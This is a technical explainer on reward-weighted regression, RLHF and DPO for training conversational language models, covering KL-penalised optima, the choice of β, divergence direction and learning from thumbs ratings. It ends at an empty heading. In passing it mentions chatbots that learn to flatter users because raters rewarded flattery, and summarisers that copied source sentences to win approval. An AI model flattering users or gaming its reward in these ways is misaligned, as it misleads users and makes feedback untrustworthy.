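# Reward-weighted regression, RLHF and direct preference optimisation for training conversational models

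## What the three methods are and where they came from

Reward-weighted regression (RWR), reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) are three methods for training a conversational language model on judgements of its replies. Developers apply them after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents, and usually after a shorter stage of imitating good example replies. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next word of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. All three methods try to narrow this gap with feedback, but they differ in the kind of feedback they need and in whether the model has to produce new text while it trains.

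### The language model as a policy

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For example, "learning" may be one token or two, "learn" and "-ing". Given all the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. To generate a reply, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing actions to earn reward. A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible actions in a given situation. A language model is a policy in which the situation is the conversation so far and the action is the reply. The probability that policy π gives to reply y after prompt x is usually written π(y | x), where x includes any earlier turns.

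The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a three-token reply has token probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, its probability is 0.09. The product shrinks quickly as replies get longer. Even if every token has probability 0.9, a 300-token reply has a probability of about 2 in 100 trillion. Training code therefore works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. For the three-token reply, the sum is −0.69 − 1.61 − 0.11 = −2.41, the natural logarithm of 0.09. All three methods raise or lower this log-probability.

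The simplest way to adjust it is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A developer collects prompts with good replies, often written by people, and adjusts the model's parameters to raise the log-probability of those replies. Training minimises a number called the loss, which here is −log π(y | x) averaged over the examples. The tutorial survey *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes this as behavioural cloning, the copying of an expert. Every example has equal weight, whether the reply is superb or only passable, and the loss contains no information about which replies to avoid.

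### Rewards, preference pairs and the reference model

A reward is a number that grades a reply or a whole conversation. It can come from a person, an automatic test or a second model, but people are poor at giving such numbers directly. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that raters in early trials struggled to make consistent fine distinctions on an absolute scale, while comparisons carried nearly as much information as absolute scores in synthetic tests. A preference pair avoids the need for a score by recording which of two replies to the same prompt was chosen and which was rejected. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The chosen reply drafts a polite apology, and the rejected one advises the student to say they were busy and let the professor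 deal with it.

A reward model is a separate network trained to score the chosen reply in each pair higher than the rejected one. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance that a person prefers one reply to the other depends only on the difference between their rewards. If the rewards are equal, each reply has a 50% chance of being preferred. If one reward is higher by 1, that reply has about a 73% chance. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change these chances, so a reward of 0 has no special meaning.

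The reference model is a frozen copy of the model from which training starts, usually the SFT model. It is used to keep the policy from drifting too far during training, and KL divergence measures that drift. For two distributions P and Q, KL(P ‖ Q) is the average of log(P/Q) over outcomes drawn from P.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible replies, A and B. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and after training the policy gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. Then:

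- KL(policy ‖ reference) = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37
- KL(reference ‖ policy) = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51

The order matters more as the policy becomes more extreme. If the policy never produces B, the first quantity rises only to 0.69, while the second becomes infinite. The RLHF penalty puts the policy first, so it can stay finite even when the policy stops producing some of the reference model's replies. SFT in effect minimises a divergence with the demonstrator first, which pushes the model to cover everything the demonstrator does.

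Ziegler and colleagues penalised this drift to preserve variety in the output and to keep the policy within the range of text on which the reward model is reliable. They had asked raters to judge only style, so it was the penalty that kept the text coherent and on topic in their experiments. A setting called beta (β) controls how heavily drift is penalised relative to reward. When β is small, the policy can move a long way from the reference model in order to increase reward.

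### The methods in outline

**Reward-weighted regression** uses prompts, replies and a reward for each reply. It doesn't need pairs of replies, and the replies can come from people, the model itself or another model. Training is the same as SFT, except that each reply's loss is multiplied by a weight, which may be the reward itself or an exponential of it. Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*, used exp(R/β), where R is the reward. A reply with reward 2 then counts about 7.4 times as much as a reply with reward 0 when β = 1, but only about 1.5 times as much when β = 5. The resulting policy imitates the better replies more strongly. As long as the weights are positive, training doesn't push any reply down directly, so a poor reply becomes less likely only because others become more likely.

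**RLHF** uses preference pairs and additional prompts without replies. In the first stage, the developer trains a reward model on the pairs. In the second, the policy generates new replies to the prompts and the reward model scores them. A KL penalty for drift from the reference model is subtracted from the scores, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then makes high-scoring replies more likely. The standard algorithm has been proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far the policy can move in one update. PPO typically uses four networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a critic that estimates the expected reward. RLHF produces a trained policy and a reusable reward model. It is an online method, because the training replies come from the current policy.

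**DPO** trains a policy directly from preference pairs and a reference model, without a separate reward model. For each pair, it computes the log-probability of both replies under the policy and the reference model. It adjusts the policy so that the chosen reply gains more, relative to the reference model, than the rejected reply does. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) justified this by showing that, at the optimum of the RLHF objective, the ratio of policy to reference probability encodes the reward, up to a term that cancels when two replies to the same prompt are compared. Standard DPO is offline, meaning that the dataset is fixed and the model generates nothing during training.

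### From robot arms to chatbots

Reward-weighted regression, the oldest of the three methods, comes from robotics. In *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, Peters and Schaal (2007) wanted a robot arm to learn which motor commands would move its hand along a given path. Many commands produce the same hand movement, so the reward favoured those that required less effort. Gradient methods seemed too slow for learning on a running robot, and random search could jump to commands that should never be run on a physical machine.

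Their method built on a framework that Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton published in 1997. The robot tries slightly noisy commands, a formula converts each reward into a positive weight, and a weighted regression fits the policy to the commands tried. This cycle then repeats. The weights had to be positive because the derivation treats rewards as if they were probabilities. In simulation, an arm with three degrees of freedom took about two hours of real-time training to learn commands almost identical to the mathematically optimal ones. An arm with seven took about six hours and followed its path nearly as well, though its commands were further from the optimum. In both cases the reward arrived immediately after each command, which does not happen in a long conversation.

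Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019) made two changes to RWR in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*. They reused data from earlier versions of the policy, whereas standard RWR discards each batch after one update. They also replaced the reward in the exponential with the advantage, which is the reward minus the reward expected in that situation. This second change could matter for a chatbot. Suppose every reply to an easy question scores about 9 and the best reply to a hard question scores 3. With β = 1 and raw rewards, even mediocre answers to the easy question would each count about 400 times as much as the best answer to the hard one. Subtracting the expected reward removes that distortion. In their experiments on simulated bodies, this subtraction was crucial to performance.

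RLHF developed separately. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) replaced the usual reward signal with a person's comparisons of short stretches of behaviour, and first applied the method to simulated robots and Atari games. Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to a language model with 774 million parameters, using a KL penalty from earlier work by Natasha Jaques and others. They trained it with 5,000 comparisons to continue stories in a requested style, and raters preferred its text to the untuned model's 86% of the time. Summarisation went less smoothly, as models trained with 60,000 comparisons mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Raters liked these summaries, possibly because copying was a quick sign of accuracy.

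Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI produced InstructGPT and made RLHF the standard recipe. About 40 contractors supplied the human data. The team used roughly 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Labellers preferred the replies of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. That comparison measures the effect of the whole recipe, including SFT. The team's separate comparison with SFT models isolates the effect of reinforcement learning, and labellers again preferred the models trained with PPO.

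The recipe was expensive and hard to run reliably, and DPO offered a way to avoid most of it. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on sentiment control, summarisation and single-turn dialogue, using models of up to 6 billion parameters. Adoption took a few months. According to Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of an online book on RLHF, developers first had to discover that DPO needs surprisingly low learning rates. In October 2023 the Zephyr model showed that DPO worked, and Llama 3 Instruct and the Tülu models later used it too.

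Reward weighting did poorly in an early test on chatbots. In 2023, Hu and colleagues at NVIDIA compared RWR with SFT, PPO and two other methods on an 8-billion-parameter model. Human reviewers ranked RWR last. GPT-4, used as a judge, gave it an average score of 5.62, against 6.45 for SFT and 7.02 for PPO. The settings may partly explain these results. Most rewards lay between −2.5 and 2.5 and β was 5, so most weights lay between about 0.6 and 1.6. The data included replies from preference pairs, and with weights this close together, rejected replies would still have had considerable influence on training.

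Several groups returned to reward-weighted regression in 2025, mostly seeking a simpler method than PPO that used more of the feedback than DPO does. *RLHF in an SFT Way* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) derived exponential weights from the same optimum that underlies DPO, and reported an average gain of 7.16% over DPO on helpfulness and harmlessness. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) made the method online. The model generates several replies, another language model scores them, and each reply's weight depends on its advantage. The paper also found that AI judges' numerical scores matched human preferences more often than their pairwise choices did. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) used reward-weighted regression to connect SFT and reinforcement learning in theory.

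Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, applied reward weighting to whole conversations. They object that picking the best conversations for SFT, or sorting replies into chosen and rejected for DPO, reduces a graded reward to a yes or a no. This does lose information, but experiments are needed to show how much that matters in practice, and the answer depends on how reliable the grades are.

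### What is special about conversation

A program can check the answer to an arithmetic problem but not the quality of most conversational replies, about which careful people disagree. When Ziegler and colleagues chose the best of four texts themselves, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The labellers for InstructGPT agreed about 73% of the time. A reward learned from such data estimates what a certain group of people tend to prefer, and some of the differences it records are noise.

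Raters also often record approval, and they can approve of an answer that is neither useful nor true. Hu and colleagues' reviewers judged replies on richness of content, clarity and friendliness of tone but did not check whether they were true, so a fluent, warm and mistaken answer could do well. Ouyang and colleagues noted that their labellers had not written the prompts and could misjudge what the user wanted. None of the three training methods corrects for these problems, because each trains the model to produce more of whatever the feedback rewarded.

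InstructGPT's reinforcement learning treated each prompt as a complete episode with one reply and one reward, and chat made up only 8.4% of the prompts in its reward-model data. Real conversations continue after one reply, and a turn's value can depend on what follows. A clarifying question, for example, is useful only if the user's response leads to a better answer, and a rater who sees the question alone may well prefer a confident guess.

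Mukherjee and colleagues therefore treat the entire conversation, including both the model's and the user's turns, as one trajectory with a single reward at the end. Training adjusts only the model's turns, since the developer cannot control what users write. The final reward does not show which of the model's turns earned it, and their method gives each of them an equal share of the credit.

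## Deciding what the trained model should aim at

Before collecting feedback, a developer has to decide how strongly the trained model should favour better replies over the ones it already tends to give. Always producing the highest-scoring reply is rarely a sensible aim, because the scores are noisy and people often want some variety. RLHF expresses the compromise as a formula that determines exactly how probable each reply should be. Exponentially weighted regression and DPO can produce the same probabilities in other ways, while regression weighted by the raw reward produces different ones.

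### The objective and its optimum

Suppose a user writes that a houseplant is wilting, and the model has only three possible replies. Reply A only suggests watering it more, B lists common causes, and C lists the same causes and explains how to tell them apart. The reference model gives these replies probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their rewards are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9.

RLHF looks for the policy π that maximises

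J(π) = expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ reference).

With β = 0.5, a policy identical to the reference model scores 0.43, its expected reward, because its KL penalty is zero. A policy that always gives C has a reward of 0.9, but its KL divergence is ln(1/0.2) ≈ 1.61, so it scores only about 0.10. The best policy lies between these two and can be found algebraically. Let r(y) be the reward of reply y and π_ref(y) its probability under the reference model. The formulas omit the prompt because it is fixed.

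1. In full, the objective is J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π_ref(y)], where each sum runs over all replies.
2. Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))].
3. The quantities π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) don't generally add up to 1. Call their total Z, the normaliser. Dividing by it gives a proper probability distribution, q(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.
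4. Putting Z × q(y) into step 2 gives J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ q).

The normaliser Z doesn't depend on the policy. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The unique best policy is therefore q, which is the reference probability times exp(reward/β), divided by Z.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, sets out this identity. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, uses calculus to derive the same optimum, finding the point where no small change in the replies' probabilities improves J. At that point, r(y) − β log[q(y)/π_ref(y)] has the same value for every reply. If one reply had a higher value than another, moving some probability from the lower to the higher would raise J.

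For β = 0.5, the factor exp(r/β) is about 1.49 for A, 2.72 for B and 6.05 for C. Multiplying by the reference probabilities gives 0.746, 0.815 and 1.210, which add up to 2.77. Dividing by that total gives the policy's probabilities, 0.27, 0.29 and 0.44. This policy scores 0.51. The table compares it with the policy for a smaller β and with raw weighting, which is explained later in this section.

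| Policy | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Exponential, β = 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| Exponential, β = 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 1.46 |
| Raw reward | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.18 |

### How β shapes the target

Z cancels when one compares two replies, so their relative probability is easy to calculate:

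q(C)/q(A) = [π_ref(C)/π_ref(A)] × exp((r(C) − r(A))/β).

The formula includes the reference model's probabilities at every β. In the example, the reference model gives A 2.5 times the probability of C, and if β is above about 0.76, A remains more likely than C even at the optimum.

Small values of β have the opposite effect. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) considers two replies that are equally likely under the reference model and differ in reward by 0.1. With β = 0.001, which the paper describes as commonly used, the optimum makes the better reply more than 10^43 times as likely as the other. If the rewards come from people who disagree roughly a quarter of the time, a gap of 0.1 may be noise.

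This weakens the conclusion in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) that a KL penalty prevents collapse onto a few options. The paper correctly proves that the optimum gives a non-zero probability to every option the reference model can produce, but that probability can be too small to matter. At β = 0.1, reply A has a probability of 0.002, so most users would never see it.

Changing β doesn't alter the relative probability of two replies with equal rewards. The exponential factor is the same for both, so a good but unusual reply stays as rare relative to a common one as it was in the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues change the rewards instead. They set a threshold for a good reply, take the good reply that is most probable under the reference model, and raise the rewards of the rarer good ones until all are equally probable at the optimum. With a threshold of 0.5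 and β = 0.1, the houseplant target becomes 0.04, 0.48 and 0.48. This suits a developer who wants variety and distrusts small differences in score, but it discards the information that C is better than B.

The same β can also have very different effects on different models. Dymetman shows this for rewards that are either 0 or 1, such as a rater's verdict on whether a reply is acceptable. With such rewards, the odds of an acceptable reply are exp(1/β) times as high under the optimal model as under the reference model. To reach 90% acceptable replies, a model that starts at 10% needs β ≈ 0.23, and one that starts at 50% needs β ≈ 0.45. A model already at 90% needs no change, which corresponds to an infinite β. Dymetman therefore suggests estimating the starting rate from a batch of the reference model's replies, then choosing a target success rate and calculating β from it. Graded rewards have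 no such simple formula, but a developer can still estimate the target model's expected reward by reweighting a sample of reference replies.

Some developers set β to zero. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert lists several 2026 recipes without a KL penalty, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3. In TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final version dropped it. The formula for q is undefined at β = 0. If several replies share the top reward, every policy that produces only those replies is equally good, and the details of training determine which one results. Lambert also notes that rewards from automatic checks are much harder to over-optimise than a reward model's scores. Most training of conversational models relies on reward model scores, so these recipes are a poor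 precedent for conversational training.

### The Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, observed that the optimum has the form of Bayes' rule. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by how well that hypothesis fits the evidence, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Here the reference model supplies the prior, and exp(r/β) corresponds to the fit to the evidence. In the houseplant example with β = 0.5, the prior odds of C against A are 0.4 to 1. Multiplying them by exp(1.4) ≈ 4.06 gives posterior odds of about 1.62 to 1.

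On this view, the KL penalty is part of the goal, not just a way to stabilise training. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring reply. Korbak and colleagues stressed that this would happen even with a perfect reward and unlimited exploration, so better feedback alone would not restore variety.

Their reading also separates choosing a target from approximating it. A chatbot that flatters its users may have a bad target, because raters rewarded flattery, or a good target that training failed to reach, and these problems need different remedies. Since the target is just a distribution, a developer can also specify one that doesn't come from a graded reward. To stop a chatbot swearing, for instance, the developer can take the reference model's distribution, remove every reply that contains a swear word, and rescale the probabilities of the rest.

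The analogy has limits. A reward isn't an observation with a known probability, so Fan calls exp(r/β) a pseudo-likelihood. Bayes' rule doesn't determine β, and Korbak and colleagues conceded that their view offers little help in choosing such settings. Their view also didn't explain why, in earlier RLHF experiments, reward grew roughly as the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model.

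### Two ways to approach the optimum

A developer who knows the formula for q still needs a model that follows it. Z is a sum over every possible reply, and there are far too many to list. RLHF and exponentially weighted regression both avoid computing this sum by adjusting a policy until it is close to q, but they measure closeness in opposite directions.

RLHF minimises KL(π ‖ q), known as the reverse KL, because the policy affects J only through that term in step 4 above. The average is over replies from the policy, so the model has to generate text during training. For each reply, the training code needs the reward and the log-probability under both the policy and the reference model, but it doesn't need Z.

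Exponentially weighted regression minimises KL(q ‖ π), the forward KL. Expanding this gives Σ q(y) log q(y) − Σ q(y) log π(y), and only the second sum depends on the policy. After substituting the formula for q, the task is to maximise

(1/Z) Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) log π(y).

This is an average over reference replies, so a developer can estimate it by sampling from the reference model and running SFT with weights of exp(r/β). Suppose 1,000 sampled replies to the houseplant question consist of 500 copies of A, 300 of B and 200 of C. With β = 0.5, the weighted counts are about 746, 815 and 1,210. A model that fits these counts gives the three replies probabilities of 0.27, 0.29 and 0.44, which match the optimum.

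The result depends on where the replies come from. If the developer instead used a dataset with equal numbers of A, B and C, the same weights would lead to 0.15, 0.26 and 0.59, because the dataset would replace the reference model as the prior. With many prompts, Z also matters because it differs between them. Dividing each weight by an estimate of Z, as Du and colleagues do, evens out easy and hard prompts, much as subtracting the expected reward does.

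Fan describes RLHF and reward-weighted SFT as equivalent only in that they share a target. In Fan's experiments on Qwen3 models, methods with equally detailed learning signals produced nearly identical updates when the sampled replies covered the target well, but their updates diverged when coverage was poor.

The direction of the penalty in J is a separate choice from the direction in which a method approaches q. Reversing the penalty to KL(reference ‖ π) changes the target itself. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the new optimum is β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a number, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the houseplant example with β = 0.1, this gives probabilities of about 0.07, 0.07 and 0.86 instead of 0.00, 0.03 and 0.97. The reversed penalty leaves more probability on A and B, but maximising this objective isn't the same as minimising a forward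 KL to any fixed target.

### When the model cannot match the optimum

Both divergences are zero when π equals q, so the direction affects the best solution only if the model cannot represent q exactly. In that case, forward KL heavily penalises the policy for neglecting replies that the target produces, and reverse KL heavily penalises it for producing replies that the target almost rules out. This is the source of the common slogan that forward KL is mode-covering and reverse KL is mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak in the distribution, such as a cluster of likely replies. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (Jha, Liao and colleagues, 2026), for example, applies these labels to SFT and reinforcement learning without qualification.

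The argument behind the slogan is sometimes taken too far. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on diffusion models, points out that an option with zero probability under the policy adds nothing to the reverse KL, but wrongly infers that a policy can collapse onto one mode without penalty. The probability taken from one reply has to go to another, and giving a reply too much probability raises the reverse KL. In the houseplant example with β = 0.5, a policy that always gives C has a reverse KL of 0.83 from the optimum. A policy free to choose any three probabilities would lower this by moving back to the optimal values of 0.27, 0.29 and 0.44.

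GX-Chen and colleagues tested the slogan on a target with two peaks. They fitted a single bell curve, which can't have two peaks, and found that reverse KL placed the curve over one peak while forward KL spread it across both. With a flexible distribution that could take any shape, both directions recovered both peaks. Language models are much closer to the flexible case, so a lack of variety after RLHF may simply mean that β was small and the optimum itself was narrow. At β = 0.1 in the houseplant example, either direction produces a model that gives C 97% of the time.

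Dymetman, however, cites work showing that, for some language models and simple pass-or-fail tests, no model of the same kind can produce the passing outputs in the same relative proportions as the reference model. In a toy experiment that shows what can follow, the outputs are sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence passes if its first and last tokens match. The policy chooses the last token based only on the middle one, so it can't directly match it to the first.

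About 35% of the reference model's sequences passed. When Dymetman trained the policy with the RLHF objective at β = 0.1, nearly all passed, but 97% of them were the same sequence. The policy closest, by forward KL, to the distribution of the reference model's passing sequences produced much more varied output, but only about 39% of it passed. Regression on unlimited reference samples with weights of 0 and 1 would produce this second policy. For a chatbot, the equivalent choice would be between repeating one acceptable answer and giving a wide range of mostly unacceptable ones, and which is worse depends on the use.

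Training can also go wrong when the model is flexible enough to match the target exactly. Dymetman repeated the experiment with such a policy, which could see both earlier tokens. With a small β it still collapsed, because the pull towards passing sequences was so strong early on. Starting from a policy trained with a moderate β largely avoided the collapse.

Others put more of the blame on the divergence. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the loss of variety in reasoning models to reverse KL and approximates a forward KL over groups of sampled answers. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) makes a similar case, and according to Dymetman, its alternatives to reverse KL improved accuracy both on single attempts and over many. Two other papers give less support for switching to forward KL. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), a reverse-KL penalty worked better than a forward-KL one for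 mathematics with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, probably because the forward penalty kept the output too varied. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared five penalties and found that the standard forward and reverse versions each either lost accuracy or drifted from the reference model's mix of correct answers. The penalty it proposes avoided these problems better. All four papers study tasks where a program can check the answer, so they are only indirect evidence about conversation.

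In a visual navigation experiment that Lambert describes, SFT preserved less of a model's old abilities than reinforcement learning did, the opposite of what the slogan suggests. Researchers trained models on compass directions and then tested them on left and right. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the left-and-right version from 80.8% to 91.8%, while SFT reduced it to 1.3%. Forward KL makes a model cover its training data but does not protect abilities missing from that data. Regression on the reference model's own replies may be less destructive than SFT on replies from another source, because its data resemble what the model already does.

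### Weighting by the raw reward

A developer can instead skip the exponential and multiply each reply's SFT loss by its reward, which gives a different target. Of the 1,000 reference replies to the houseplant question, the 500 copies of A now count as 100, the 300 of B as 150 and the 200 of C as 180. Dividing by the total of 430 gives target probabilities of 0.23, 0.35 and 0.42. In general, the target is the reference probability times the reward, divided by a normaliser.

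These numbers look close to the exponential ones at β = 0.5, but the resemblance depends on the reward scale. If the developer adds 1 to every reward, the raw target becomes 0.42, 0.31 and 0.27, and A, the worst reply, is again the most likely. Adding 10 brings the target almost back to the reference model. An exponential target doesn't change, because adding a constant multiplies every weight by the same factor, which then cancels. *DDO-RM* (Zhang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) relies on this when it subtracts the average reward before constructing its target.

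A reward model trained on comparisons has an arbitrary zero, so two such models could make the same prediction for every comparison and still give different raw targets. Their scores may also be negative, and then the raw formula no longer gives a probability distribution. Raw weighting makes more sense for a score with a meaningful zero, such as the fraction of a user's requirements that a reply met.

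Raw weighting has no β, so changing how far one round of training moves the model means changing the rewards. Doubling every reward doesn't change the raw target, but it sharpens the exponential one as much as halving β would. Raw weighting also moves the model slightly further from the reference than necessary, because the exponential form has the lowest KL divergence from the reference of all policies with a given expected reward. At the raw target's expected reward of 0.60, an exponential policy would have a KL divergence of 0.176, against 0.184 for the raw one. The difference is tiny here and would rarely decide which target to use.

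When rewards are either 0 or 1, raw weighting amounts to ordinary SFT on the acceptable replies, and its target is the reference model's distribution with the unacceptable replies removed. Dymetman proves that the exponential target approaches the same distribution as β shrinks towards zero.

### What DPO can learn from comparisons

DPO starts from the same optimum. Rearranging the formula for q gives

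r(y) = β log[q(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z.

The last term cancels in the reward differences that the Bradley–Terry model uses, so DPO can put the policy in the place of q and fit it to the recorded preferences. For a pair with chosen reply c and rejected reply l, the loss is

−log σ(β log[π(c)/π_ref(c)] − β log[π(l)/π_ref(l)]),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns a difference into a probability.

Suppose many people compare the houseplant replies and the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly. They prefer B to A 57% of the time, C to B 60% of the time and C to A 67% of the time. To match these rates with β = 0.5, the policy must make B about 1.09 times and C about 1.62 times as likely as A. The only probabilities that have those ratios and add up to 1 are 0.27 for A, 0.29 for B and 0.44 for C. Comparing A with B and B with C would be enough, because those two reward differences add up to the difference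 between A and C. This ideal case assumes plenty of votes on each pair and a model able to fit them.

Now suppose that C never appears in a pair. The data still fix the ratio of B to A at 1.09, but they contain no information about C. Probabilities of 0.43, 0.47 and 0.10 for A, B and C give the same loss as 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90, apart from rounding. The loss uses the reference model's probabilities only for replies in the pairs, so it does not keep C near its original 0.2. C's final probability depends on how the network generalises from A and B and on when training stops.

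In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) give a starker example with three possible replies. The reference model never gives the third, and the only comparison favours the first over the second. A policy that gives the third reply 90% of the time still minimises the DPO loss, as long as it never gives the second. The RLHF optimum never gives the third reply, because its probability for each reply is a multiple of the reference model's, which is zero for the third. They also trained small networks on a problem with eight prompts and eight replies, where the preference pairs covered only some of the replies. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered reply from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some uncovered replies, but the KL penalty kept PPO from making them likely.

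However, the gap in the data remains, so RLHF relies on the reward model's estimate for C. With β = 0.5 and the correct rewards for A and B, an estimated reward of 0.35 would leave C's probability at about 0.21, close to where it started. An estimate of 2 would raise it to 0.87. The penalty limits the damage from a bad estimate, and people can catch the error by rating some of the policy's new replies.

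Exponentially weighted regression makes the opposite error. If C is missing from its data, a flexible model trained to convergence gives A and B probabilities of 0.48 and 0.52 and stops producing C. Adding C to the data with a reward fixes this without requiring any comparisons.

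## Collecting feedback in the form each method needs

The missing reply C can be added to the RWR data once it has a score, but DPO needs someone to compare C with another reply. The table shows what each method needs and whether it can use the ratings that users leave in ordinary chat logs.

| Method | Feedback | Other inputs | Thumbs up or down on single replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| RWR | A score for each reply | None, if the replies come from the reference model | Usable directly as scores |
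| RLHF | Preference pairs | The reference model, and prompts for which the policy writes fresh replies | Usable if the reward model learns to predict ratings instead of comparisons |
| DPO | Preference pairs | The reference model | Usable only where a log has a liked and a disliked reply to the same prompt |

Scores convert easily into pairs, because the higher-scoring reply becomes the chosen one. Converting pairs into scores requires a reward model, so a developer who has only comparisons must train one before using RWR.

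### Learning from thumbs up and thumbs down

In *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024) argue that ratings of single replies are much more plentiful than comparisons. Users give such ratings in passing, while comparisons generally come from paid raters. Comparisons may also get harder as models improve, because raters then have to choose between two strong replies.

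RWR can train on a log of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but it makes poor use of the thumbs-down ones because its weights can't directly lower a reply's probability. Two newer methods can lower it directly.

Richemond and colleagues call theirs direct reward optimisation (DRO). It starts from the same optimum q as DPO, which satisfies

r(y) − V = β log[q(y)/π_ref(y)], where V = β log Z.

V cancels when DPO compares two replies but not when there is only one, so DRO trains a second network to predict V from the prompt. DRO replaces q with the policy and minimises the squared difference between the two sides of the equation.

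V adjusts each rating for how easy the prompt is. Suppose users like 90% of the reference model's replies to one prompt and 10% of those to another. With rewards of 1 and 0 and β = 0.5, V is about 0.95 for the easy prompt and 0.25 for the hard one. A thumbs up means the reply's probability should rise by only about 9% on the easy prompt, but should be multiplied by 4.5 on the hard one. A thumbs down on the easy prompt means the reply's probability should fall to about 15% of its former value.

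Richemond and colleagues prove that this loss has a unique optimum, the RLHF policy, if the logged replies cover everything the reference model can produce. No real log covers every possible reply, so the result depends partly on how the two networks generalise.

KTO, short for Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, avoids the second network. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, took its shape from prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. Let s = log[π(y)/π_ref(y)], the amount by which training has raised a reply's log-probability. The losses are

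- for a liked reply, λ_D × [1 − σ(β(s − z))]
- for a disliked reply, λ_U × [1 − σ(β(z − s))]

where σ is the same function as in DPO and z is the reference point, the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model. Since z is the average of s over the policy's own replies, a liked reply has to gain more than the average reply does. Computing z exactly would require sampling from the policy. KTO instead matches each prompt in a batch with the reply to a different prompt, averages their values of s, and replaces a negative average with zero.

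The weights λ_D and λ_U correct for unbalanced logs. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the liked replies between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the disliked ones. If a log has ten disliked replies for every liked one, this means setting λ_D between 10 and 15 when λ_U = 1. When they discarded 90% of the liked replies in a test on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, KTO still did better than DPO trained on the full data.

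They also tested KTO on Mistral-7B with only one reply per prompt. It won 63.1% of comparisons with human-approved target replies, against 60.0% for DPO, which was trained on every pair. Each figure has a margin of error of nearly four points, so this shows that KTO can perform about as well as DPO with less data, but not that it is better. Both experiments used labels from preference datasets, whereas ratings in a real log come only from users who chose to rate, and some of those users reward flattery.

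KTO shares one reference point across all prompts in a batch. Richemond and colleagues object that this ignores differences in V, such as those between the easy and hard prompts above. DRO beat KTO in their experiments, which used T5 models with up to 3 billion parameters and UltraFeedback, a public dataset of scored replies.

*Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* (Faye, Azzag and Lebbah, 2025) removes DRO's second network by estimating Z as the sum of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) over the replies that the dataset contains for each prompt. The method outperformed DRO and KTO on UltraFeedback, where a prompt can have several scored replies. However, it looks unsuitable for an ordinary chat log. If a prompt has only one rated reply, the sum has one term, and the formula sets that reply's target probability to 1 whatever its rating. The model would then learn to repeat a reply even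 if the user gave it a thumbs down.

### What pairs and filters discard

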